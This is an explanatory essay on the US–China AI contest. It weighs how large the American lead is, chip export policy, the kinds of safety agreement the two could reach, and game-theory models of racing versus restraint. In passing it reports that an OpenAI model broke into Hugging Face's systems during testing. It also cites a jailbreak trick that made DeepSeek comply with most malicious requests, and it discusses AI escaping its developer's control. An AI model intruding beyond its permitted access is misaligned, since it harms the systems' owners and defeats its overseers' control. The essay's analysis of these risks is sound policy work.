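# The United States, China and advanced AI: how large the American lead is, and whether the two can agree on safety standards

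## The two countries' AI industries and what a lead or a standard can mean

The United States and China are home to nearly all the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American officials say their country leads by a wide margin. Others put the lead at months, and doubt that any safety standard will hold unless China accepts it too. A safety standard here is a shared rule on how developers and governments test, report on, use or limit advanced AI. The dispute became more important in 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at their summits. But "lead" and "standard" can each mean several things. A country can be ahead in models and behind in using them, and "agreeing standards" can mean anything from adopting a common glossary to halting development.

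### The companies and the agencies

The most important American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok. China's developers include both technology giants and start-ups. Alibaba, the online retailer and cloud provider, makes the Qwen models, and the phone maker Xiaomi makes MiMo. DeepSeek, Moonshot (the Kimi models) and Z.ai (the GLM models; many sources still use its older name, Zhipu) focus almost entirely on AI.

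The Chinese firms are much smaller than the American ones. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from late 2026. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* puts DeepSeek's headcount at the end of 2025 at one-twentieth of Anthropic's. Yet DeepSeek made the contest front-page news in January 2025 with a model that rivalled the best American ones and that the company claimed had cost only $6 million to train. Nvidia, the American firm whose chips most developers want, lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day.

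The Commerce Department has two of Washington's main AI policy tools. It writes the export controls, which require a licence to sell advanced chips and chip-making machines abroad, and its standards institute, NIST, houses the office that tests AI models. Until recently that office was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its published evaluations carry the older name. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

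Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did much of the preparation for the AI talks with Beijing. A Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October, coordinates the federal effort; Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include Bessent and Vice President JD Vance (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In China, the State Council, the cabinet, sets the national plans for AI, and the Cyberspace Administration of China reviews chatbots before companies offer them to the public.

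In the American names, "super intelligence" means the same as "artificial intelligence". On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order ties the new term to the definition of artificial intelligence already in federal law, which is broad enough to cover a spam filter (the full text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). The order changes no statute and binds no private party, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's briefing *What’s In A Name?* (2026). It gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could enact.

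Researchers had long used "super intelligence" to mean AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities in every respect, which nobody has yet achieved (Yadav, *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*). But in American official texts of late 2026, "SI" means AI in general, so a promise in them about "super intelligence" is not specifically about machines that outthink people. Chinese texts say "AI". The White House announced in September that both leaders had agreed on the new term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). After the next meeting, in November, however, Bessent spoke of "SI", while Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi spoke of "AI" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

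### How developers train, run and release a model

The models in question are neural networks. Each consists of a very long list of numbers, its parameters or weights, which turn an input text into a prediction of what comes next. The numbers start out random. In pre-training the developer feeds trillions of words through the network, and after each batch an algorithm nudges the weights in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Post-training follows: the developer trains the model on worked examples and sets it tasks such as programming problems, reinforcing whatever led to a good result. Post-training turns a predictor of text into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out long tasks by itself. It used to be the cheap part. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early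 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. (A developer can also train its model on the answers of a stronger one, so that it picks up some of the same abilities. This is distillation, and American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing it on a large scale.)

Compute is the processing power that all this uses up, and engineers count it in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). For pre-training, a common rule of thumb is

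$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters at work on each piece of text and $D$ the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens. It needs about $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, performs roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second on paper and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so a single chip would need some 950 years. Ten thousand chips would need five weeks. They would also have to exchange results all the time, which is why memory and fast connections count as well as raw arithmetic, and why a larger heap of weaker chips is only a partial substitute.

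Running a finished model takes less work per token than training it, about $2N$ operations, but the work continues for as long as the model is in use. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, handled 180 trillion tokens a day through its Doubao models in June 2026, according to OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*, a Korean report from that autumn. If the invented model above carried that traffic, one day of use would take three times as much arithmetic as its whole pre-training. A shortage of chips therefore limits both how strong a model a country can build and how many people it can serve.

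The leading American companies mostly sell closed access. Customers send requests over the internet, and the weights stay on the company's own machines. Most of the Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, so anyone can download, run and alter them. The division is not strictly national, since OpenAI has released an open-weight family, gpt-oss. A model can also be closed at launch and opened later. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and scheduled the release of its weights for a later date, 27 July. Outside developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves until then, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out.

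Open-weight models still need chips to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one copy of the model needs at least 35 of them just to fit in memory. Most users rent that capacity. Airbnb, whose customer-service agent uses Qwen, says it runs Chinese models only through American-based providers, which keep its data separate, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

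Whether a model is closed or open-weight makes a large difference to safety rules. A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, fix faults or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, and a user with modest means can often train an open-weight model to stop refusing requests. Any rule that depends on the developer's continuing control therefore has to take effect before the weights are released.

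### Four senses of being ahead

In the simplest sense, the country with the best model leads. The lead is usually measured by the capability lag, which is the time between a model's release and the earlier release of a rival's model of equal measured ability. American models lead on most overall measures, and 80,000 Hours puts the Chinese lag at about six months. But a country can lead overall and still trail in a particular skill. Developers preferred the Chinese model Kimi K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding (building what users see on a web page) in blind comparisons that the evaluator Arena ran in the hours after K3's launch.

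Chips and computing power are inputs to models, so a lead in them is different from a lead in model performance. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, warns against reading that as a hidden Chinese lead, because industry uses almost two-thirds of the power and no amount of it replaces the advanced chips and memory that China lacks. Her larger complaint is that American debate combines such inputs with commercial uses into a general feeling that China is catching up, regardless of how the models score. This seems true of much of the debate, and it is the main reason to separate the different senses of a lead.

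Adoption can mean either how widely the world uses a country's AI models or how deeply the country's own firms use AI. China does well on the first measure. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) argues that Beijing is pursuing this kind of adoption and promotes cheap, open-weight, exportable systems over the most powerful ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, though much of that use is hard to trace. OhmyNews reports that one index put the Chinese share of traffic among the top 50 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which programmers reach many companies' models, at about 69% in late October. American models still received more of the spending, and such figures exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

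How deeply each economy uses AI is more disputed. China's State Council wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach over 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, has said China is many steps ahead in putting AI to work. The Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika, summarizing an essay in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*, presents the opposite case. It reports that American companies use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese ones, and that small Chinese hospitals trying to install DeepSeek found they had no systems to collect the data it needed. Such obstacles are one reason a government target is weak evidence of use.

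Military use is the hardest to observe, because both armed forces keep most of it secret. The Pentagon's AI office, now the Super Intelligence Office, supports the Maven Smart System, which gathers battlefield data and helps to identify targets. American companies led in models from the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, but the Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, its hub for generative AI, only in December 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. A three-year delay gives a rival with weaker models time to put them into use first. The House report has an annex on Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force of the People's Liberation Army. If a Chinese cyber unit used a six-month-old class of model daily while its opponent was still approving a better one, China would lead in that use despite trailing in models.

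Which sense of "lead" matters depends on the concern. Someone who fears losing control of a very capable system will look at the best model and the compute behind the next one, while someone who fears dependence on Chinese software will look at adoption. For the latter, a six-month lag between Chinese models and the frontier offers little reassurance.

### What agreeing on standards could mean

"Standards" covers a similar spread. The possible agreements form a ladder, from the least demanding to the most.

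| Rung | What each government would do | Need for verification |
|---|---|---|
| Shared technical vocabulary | Use the same definitions | None |
| Exchange of testing practice | Show the other how it tests models | Little |
| Warning of incidents | Alert the other to a serious AI accident or attack | Useful, but the channel can open without it |
| Bans on certain uses | Keep AI out of listed tasks, or keep a human in charge of them | High |
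| Limits on development | Cap, delay or stop the training of stronger models | Highest |

Verification means the ways in which one party checks that the other is keeping its word. How much of it an agreement needs depends mostly on what a government could gain by cheating in secret. A government would gain nothing by cheating on an agreement about vocabulary, so such an agreement needs little or no verification. Both countries take part in a joint AI committee run by ISO and IEC, two international bodies that write industrial standards. One of the committee's standards, ISO/IEC 22989, defines terms such as "AI system" and "machine learning". The work is voluntary, and shared definitions are of some practical use when one government uses the term "SI" and the other uses "AI".

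The two countries could also exchange testing methods, since each can try out the other's for itself. CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek shows what they might share. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the office ran three DeepSeek and four American models through 19 benchmarks and tested their resistance to attack. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Those models are long out of date, but the same methods can be used on newer ones. Governments may hesitate to share the details, because a good test for dangerous abilities in hacking or biology can double as a guide to them. It would also be odd to arrange an exchange with an American testing office that no longer publishes its results.

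An incident channel is a direct line on which the governments warn each other of serious AI accidents. Washington and Beijing agreed to set one up in September 2026. The White House announcement did not specify which incidents would justify a call, what each side would disclose or when the line would start, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report. Such a line can work without inspectors, because a government that doesn't want an accident mistaken for an attack has its own reason to call. Its weakness is that if one side hides an embarrassing failure inside a laboratory, the other may never learn of it.

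Standards from bans on uses upwards depend much more on trust. Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI and, by Bessent's account, that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. Compliance is also hard to check, because a missile ordered by a person looks the same from outside as one ordered by software, and the evidence is in code and command logs that armies are reluctant to show.

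Limits on development would be the most demanding kind of standard. Governments could agree, for example, that no company may train a model with more than a fixed number of operations, or that all companies must pause for a year. A country that cheated would end up with the stronger model, so the other would need to know about every large cluster of chips and something about how it was being used. In a passage that Qian quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that democracies acting without China can slow down only as much as their lead allows. Trump has ruled out slowing down at all. Even if both governments accepted a cap on training compute, it would probably restrain mainly American developers at first, because they have about 16 times the computing power of their Chinese counterparts and would reach the cap sooner.

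## The view that the United States is well ahead and should rely on its lead

A government that believes it is winning has little reason to accept a cap that would bind its own companies first. Donald Trump takes roughly this position. He says that the United States leads in AI, that the leader in AI will come out ahead in everything else, and that the country is therefore safest if its laboratories keep developing it. Several of his officials share this conclusion, though they differ on how large the lead is and whether selling chips to China protects it.

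### What officials have claimed

Trump called the United States "the world leader in superintelligence" in his speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*. After the summit he told a Fox News correspondent, "We're leading in AI by a lot." At the White House on 20 November he put China second, suggested that no other country was close, and added that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd (2026) reported for The Epoch Times. He was already saying in November 2025 that the United States led China "by a lot on AI", according to a press pool report in the archive of The American Presidency Project. Between that remark and those of November 2026, DeepSeek released V4 and Moonshot released Kimi K3, both close to the best American models according to their makers or outside rankings, so his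 claim doesn't seem to depend on the size of the measured lead.

Bessent made separate claims about AI and chips in a CNBC interview on 20 November. On AI, he said the United States was "obviously" ahead and its laboratories had a "substantial lead". On chips, he was explaining why Chinese firms had ordered so few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips they may buy under licence. He said they were trying to build their own chip industry and were "probably many years behind". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the full sentence. Applying "many years" to AI models would imply a far larger lead than the figures other officials have given.

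David Sacks, until recently the White House "AI czar", said in June that the American lead was six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models and that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compares this finding with an independent index, which showed the gap holding steady. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had been more emphatic about CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, saying that American AI dominated and DeepSeek trailed far behind, but he was speaking of one company's models from that year.

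Other statements from the same administration are much less confident. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House subcommittee in January that America's "comfortable lead" of 2020 had begun to narrow significantly by 2024, according to The Siasat Daily's *Trump adviser warns China closing AI gap, presses Congress for action*. By August, officials were warning that Chinese laboratories were catching up fast and were considering a ban on Chinese models, according to Mint's *How America's dizzying AI strategy plays into China's hands*.

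Trump and Sacks use different estimates of the lead to support the same policy. Trump cites a large lead as proof that the present approach works, while Sacks cites a small one as proof that regulation is too risky. If the conclusion holds whether the lead is large or small, it rests on a belief about what is at stake rather than on the size of the lead.

### From leadership to fewer limits

Supporters of this view argue that AI will decide military and economic power, and that whoever leads in it will also set the practices the rest of the world follows. They say that limits binding only American companies shrink the American lead, and that an agreement binding both countries would be no better, because China might not keep it. They conclude that the best protection is to stay ahead.

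In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he told an event held by the news site Breitbart that if China pulled away "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). The American intelligence agencies express similar concern in more measured terms. In their annual threat assessment, published in March, they describe AI as a central driver of power and say Beijing aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030.

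It is harder to show that a lead of some months in models produces that power. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* calls such a lead "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb the technology. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that once models are good enough, the advantage passes to whoever deploys them faster and connects them better to command systems. The best counterargument is that a lead in AI may compound. OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers all say that their models already speed up their own research. If each model helps to build the next, the country that is eight months ahead today could be much further ahead in three years, and "winning" would have a definite meaning. The evidence for compounding is thin so far, because the widening gap that CAISI reports would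 fit it but the independent index shows a steady gap.

The claim that the leader sets the world's practice is partly about values. At the signing of Trump's executive order on AI regulation, Senator Ted Cruz said that the winner's values "will affect all of AI", and contrasted Chinese surveillance and central control with American free speech (Wichita Liberty, *Trump Signs Executive Order Centralizing AI Regulation Under Federal Control*). Kratsios makes the commercial version of the claim, and wants an export programme to make the American "stack" of chips, models and software dominant worldwide.

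But customers don't necessarily adopt the best model. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes the spread of Chinese open-weight models in the United States to their cost, ease of customization and near-frontier performance, and finds that no American open-weight model competes at the price buyers want. The chairmen compare this with the spread of Huawei equipment. A House committee warned in 2012 that the Chinese company's equipment threatened American networks, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, similarly argues that the American bet on frontier models may be losing ground to cheaper, open ones. Bessent seems to accept some of this, since he told Congress in September that the country needs more open-source models of its own (Revell, 2026, *Bessent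 says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). The leader in models can set the practice of those who buy its models, but cheap, adequate models probably matter more for everyone else.

Trump relies most often on the claim about one-sided limits. In late July, after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, he said that his administration was weighing controls but warned against falling behind China (Sinkewicz, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*, 2026). At his September meeting with Xi, he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In Shenzhen he said that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything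 to control or stifle SI". The next day he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi but has so far given no details. He has also said that he would accept "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". His tone has softened since the summer, but he still refuses to slow development.

How much of its lead the United States would lose by limiting AI development depends on the kind of limit. If the lead is eight months and American developers stop for three months while Chinese developers continue, five months remain. A rule that slowed American progress by a tenth would shorten the lead by about 1.2 months a year, so the eight months would last more than six years. An audit that delays each release by three weeks shortens the lead by three weeks in total, provided that developers keep training the next model in the meantime. The risk of losing the lead is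 therefore a strong argument against a long pause but a rather weak one against testing.

Even those estimates may overstate the loss, because they assume that China's pace doesn't depend on America's. The House committee finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and Bessent told Congress that Chinese firms distil closed American models. China denies this, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). If the accusation is right, an American pause would leave Chinese firms with fewer new models to copy, so they would slow down too. Officials who say both that China depends on American models and that it would overtake a slower America need to explain how.

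Distrust of China rules out the other way of limiting development, an agreement that binds both countries. Bessent said on 10 November that the two should "harbor no illusions" about their differences and that their interests would not always coincide. This distrust is reasonable where a government could gain a stronger model by cheating in secret. It is a much weaker objection to agreements that a government has its own reasons to keep, and the administration doesn't raise it against those. In the same speech, Bessent looked forward to exchanging methods for testing models before release. On CNBC, he said that the race and the understanding on human control of military decisions were "two very different" matters.

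### The laboratories as a shield

A second version of the argument is about defence and doesn't require a decisive victory. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories are "our shield against SI" and that "there's no turning back", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). He was referring to cyberattacks. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software can help either the bank or a thief. If an American laboratory builds such a model first and lets the bank use it, the bank can repair its systems before an equally capable Chinese model appears, perhaps with weights that any criminal can download. Eight months of warning, or even one, would be useful. This is probably the best argument for relying on the lead, because it works with a lead of the size that the administration's own testers report.

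However, Bessent overstated the role of Chinese models when he said that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". An OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing, which led Trump himself to talk about controls. American models used for defense can also carry out attacks, so they need safeguards too.

The warning time also helps only organizations that can act on it. After outages at some of the biggest American banks in November, Bessent said that J.P. Morgan had been patching its security and that the patch had caused a glitch, which he compared to a sore arm after a vaccination (CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of his *Face the Nation* interview on 22 November). Banks of that size are among the country's best-equipped defenders. A small hospital or water company would need longer to patch its systems, and might not finish in eight months.

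China can also argue that its safety depends on being ahead, and if both governments take this view, at most one of them can have the safety it wants. Chen Yixin, who heads China's state security ministry, wrote in September that AI could make it easier to find security flaws and turn them into weapons, and he gave Claude and GPT as examples.

### Selling chips or withholding them

People who agree that the United States must keep its lead disagree about whether to sell American chips to China. Lutnick has favoured selling them, as did Jensen Huang, who was chief executive of Nvidia until November. Bessent is more hawkish, and Trump has acknowledged both views, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

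Supporters of selling older chips to China argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and fund American research instead of Chinese factories. Trump said on 20 November that China has its own chip makers and would produce for itself whatever America refused to sell. Opponents argue that the Chinese substitutes are poor. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations media briefing said that the H200 was six times better than the best chip then available to China, that China did not plan to match it for two years, and that China might not make a dramatically better one for a decade. If so, each H200 sold gives Chinese developers computing power they could not get at home.

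Both camps therefore rely on the fact that Chinese chips are years behind, but they disagree about what China will do next. Selling chips to keep China dependent works only if China wants to buy them, and it no longer seems to. Nvidia disclosed in November that it had stopped shipping H200s there despite American approval, and Bessent attributed this to weak Chinese demand, according to Asianet Newsable's *Scott Bessent Says Trump-Xi Talks Did Not Address Jensen Huang*. This is a problem for Lutnick's side, because China is already pursuing the self-sufficiency that sales were meant to prevent. Refusing to sell has a different weakness, because Chinese companies can rent in other countries the chips they can't buy. Bessent said it made little sense to ban the sale of chips that a Chinese company could lease in a foreign data centre, and the administration has moved to restrict such leasing.

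Trump's position falls between the two. In November 2025 he said of the most advanced chips that "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. A year later he wanted China to have "only older chips, and we don't mind if none go", according to Montana Public Radio's *Trump holds press conference after meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026). He also promised "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build data centres abroad, on the grounds that China would take them. The host of *Face the Nation* asked Bessent about the *Wall Street Journal* editorial board's objection that Chinese rivals gain an edge if American companies can't build near their foreign customers. Bessent replied that customers can reach American data centres from anywhere. Still, the policy is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's hope of a dominant American stack,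 because keeping the hardware at home protects the American lead in hardware but may weaken its lead in foreign markets.

### If the danger is an accident

All of this assumes that the danger is a Chinese victory. Trump was asked about the risks of the technology itself in Ireland on 13 September, the day after Amodei urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen" and said that winning would help to address the risks. The commentator Bill O'Reilly said in December that Trump believes China would weaponize AI and dominate the world, but admitted that he didn't fully understand why the president seemed less worried about the technology itself (*Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI*, IBTimes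 UK, 2026).

A lead does not protect a country from its own accidents. If a model escapes its developer's control, it matters little which country built it. The leading country may even face more risk, because it encounters each new capability first and cannot learn from others' mistakes.

A good reply is that a country in the lead has time to be cautious. Amodei's remark that democracies acting alone can slow down only as much as their lead allows also means that they can slow down by that much. With an eight-month lead, the United States could spend three months on extra testing and still be ahead. A country level with its rival could not do this without falling behind. On this view, people who worry about accidents should want a large American lead, and withholding chips from China counts as a safety policy.

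But the lead improves safety only if the United States uses it to proceed more carefully, and the administration has mostly tried to extend it. The main exception is the set of voluntary standards, including independent audits, that Trump agreed with technology executives on 29 September. The lead also belongs to the country as a whole rather than to any one company. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's company had all released new models. An American laboratory that paused alone would lose its place to American rivals within weeks, whatever China did. The companies would need a rule that bound them all before they could use the national lead to slow down, and Trump usually opposes such rules when he argues for staying ahead.

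## The view that safety standards will not hold without China

An American law could bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together, so that none would fall behind the others by slowing down, but it could not bind Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. People who think safety standards need China base two separate arguments on this limit.

One argument for this view is that safety testing takes time and computing power, so a country that requires it loses ground to one that doesn't, and each government waits for the other to go first. The other argument is that unsafe AI built in one country can do harm in others. A system that escapes its developer's control can attack computers anywhere, and an open-weight model without safeguards can help terrorists anywhere, whoever built it.

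To settle the competitive worry, China would have to accept about the same delay as the United States, whatever the reason for the delay. To prevent spillover, it would have to meet a minimum safety standard but could develop AI at any speed.

Competitive pressure is easy to see among AI companies. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes a growing belief among developers that progress may soon need to slow, and that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, notes that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has let the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. Competition doesn't always prevent a pause, since OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding how good its Astra model was at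 hacking. But these examples mostly concern rivalry between American companies. Whether the American and Chinese governments face the same dilemma depends on what each thinks it could win or lose.

### When restraint pays

A small game with invented numbers shows how. The United States and China each choose to restrain AI development or to race. If both restrain, each gets 10 points. If only one races, it gains an advantage worth 3 points and the other loses 3. If both race, neither gains an advantage. Racing also risks a disaster that would take 20 points from each country. The probability of disaster is 10% if one country races, so each country's expected loss is 2 points. If both race, the probability is 15% and the expected loss is 3 points. In each cell, the American result comes first.

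| Disaster costs 20 | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 10, 10 | 5, 11 |
| **US races** | 11, 5 | 7, 7 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 11 by racing and 10 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 7 by racing and 5 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and end up with 7 when they could have had 10, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone does not solve this, because each country does better by breaking it even if it is certain the other will keep its word.

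Now let the disaster cost 40 points and leave everything else alone.

| Disaster costs 40 | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 10, 10 | 3, 9 |
| **US races** | 9, 3 | 4, 4 |

Racing alone now earns the United States 9 points, less than the 10 from mutual restraint. But if China races, the United States still does better by racing too, with 4 points instead of 3. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself, but neither wants to restrain itself alone. With these numbers, a government should restrain itself if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is above 50%. Verification could provide that confidence, but it would not be enough in the prisoner's dilemma, where a government does better by racing even if it is certain the other will restrain itself.

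More generally, let $A$ be the advantage from racing alone, $D$ the cost of a disaster, $p$ its probability if one country races and $q$ its probability if both do. Racing is the better reply to a restrained rival if

$$A > pD$$

and the better reply to a racing rival if

$$A > (q-p)D$$

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if both conditions hold and an assurance game if only the second does. With the numbers above, it becomes an assurance game when the loss from the disaster reaches 30 points. If the loss is above 60, each country would restrain itself even if the other raced.

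A government's views of the danger and the prize therefore both matter. If the advantage rises from 3 points to 5, the 40-point disaster no longer deters anyone and the prisoner's dilemma returns. When Trump says "whoever wins SI wins," he is claiming that the prize is enormous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the case for racing has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma but disputes the payoffs, arguing that supporters of racing may overestimate the benefits and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) finds a related contradiction in the writing of Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who warns that AI could escape human control but assumes that Chinese AI would remain under the control of the Chinese state. This criticism seems right, because the prize for building the winning system is small if nobody can control it.

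The last belief that matters is how much danger the second racer adds. Suppose that one reckless country creates all the risk alone, so that $p$ and $q$ are equal. Once the rival is racing, restraint does not reduce the risk, and racing is the best response however bad the disaster would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for races in which the winner gains a sizeable advantage. The players race as if there were no risk of catastrophe, however large the catastrophe would be. Greater fear makes mutual restraint more attractive but does not guarantee that the countries will achieve it.

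Both governments also have to be sufficiently afraid of a disaster. If Washington rates the harm from a disaster at 40 points and Beijing rates it at 20, Beijing races whatever Washington does. Washington can see this, so it races too. With these numbers, American alarm alone produces no restraint, which is the clearest version of the claim that standards won't hold without China. Washington would hold back regardless of what Beijing did only if it rated the harm above 60 points.

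The game is harsher than real life in one respect, because the countries choose only once. If they chose again every year, a country that cheated in the prisoner's dilemma would gain 1 point in the first year and lose 3 in every later year in which its rival raced in response. Restraint could then survive if each side noticed cheating and cared about later years. This reasoning doesn't apply for someone who believes that the first winner wins for good, because they expect no later years in which the rival could respond.

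The game also treats the two countries as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead models a leader and a laggard. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* lists the four things that decide the outcome: the gap between the two, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Under some conditions both sides pause, and under others both race. A third outcome, "Trust", resembles the assurance game. In a fourth, "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but cutting its supply of chips does not have the same effect. If that is right, persuading Beijing that the danger is real would do more for an agreement than export controls. But the result depends on quantities that nobody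 can measure well. For example, the model's 15% probability of catastrophe is the median answer to a survey.

### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses an older and simpler model, in which teams choose how careful to be rather than only whether to race. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ builds the first powerful AI, so precautions slow a team down. The AI then works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

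A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. If $e$ is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, the team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. When $\mu$ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners on safety. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

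More enmity always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. The effect of information is surprising, and putting numbers into the formulas for two teams shows how large it is.

| Chance of disaster with two teams | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu = 2$, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| $\mu = 2$, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
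| $\mu = 0.5$, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team seldom wins if skill matters a lot. When everyone's capability is public, even a very strong leader takes risks if it sees a rival close behind. Its level of safety in that case is

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second team, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3, and causes a disaster 70% of the time. At half that enmity, the same lead pays for twice the safety. This is a precise form of the idea that a lead buys caution, and it adds that hostility uses up part of what the lead could buy.

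Testing offices and research groups now publish estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models every few months, so the two countries are closest to the public case, in which every team knows every team's capability. Judging by the model, this could make a tight race more dangerous. But in the last row of the table, where enmity is lower and cutting corners gives a large advantage, the public case is safer than the one in which each team knows only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

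These percentages are not forecasts. The model has a single race with one winner, and its teams can't make agreements, so it doesn't cover the effect of knowing whether a rival is keeping a promise. In the assurance game, knowing this makes restraint easier. Ideally, an agreement would let inspectors see whether China is following the rules without revealing much about how strong its next model is, but this might be hard to do.

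### The July break-in

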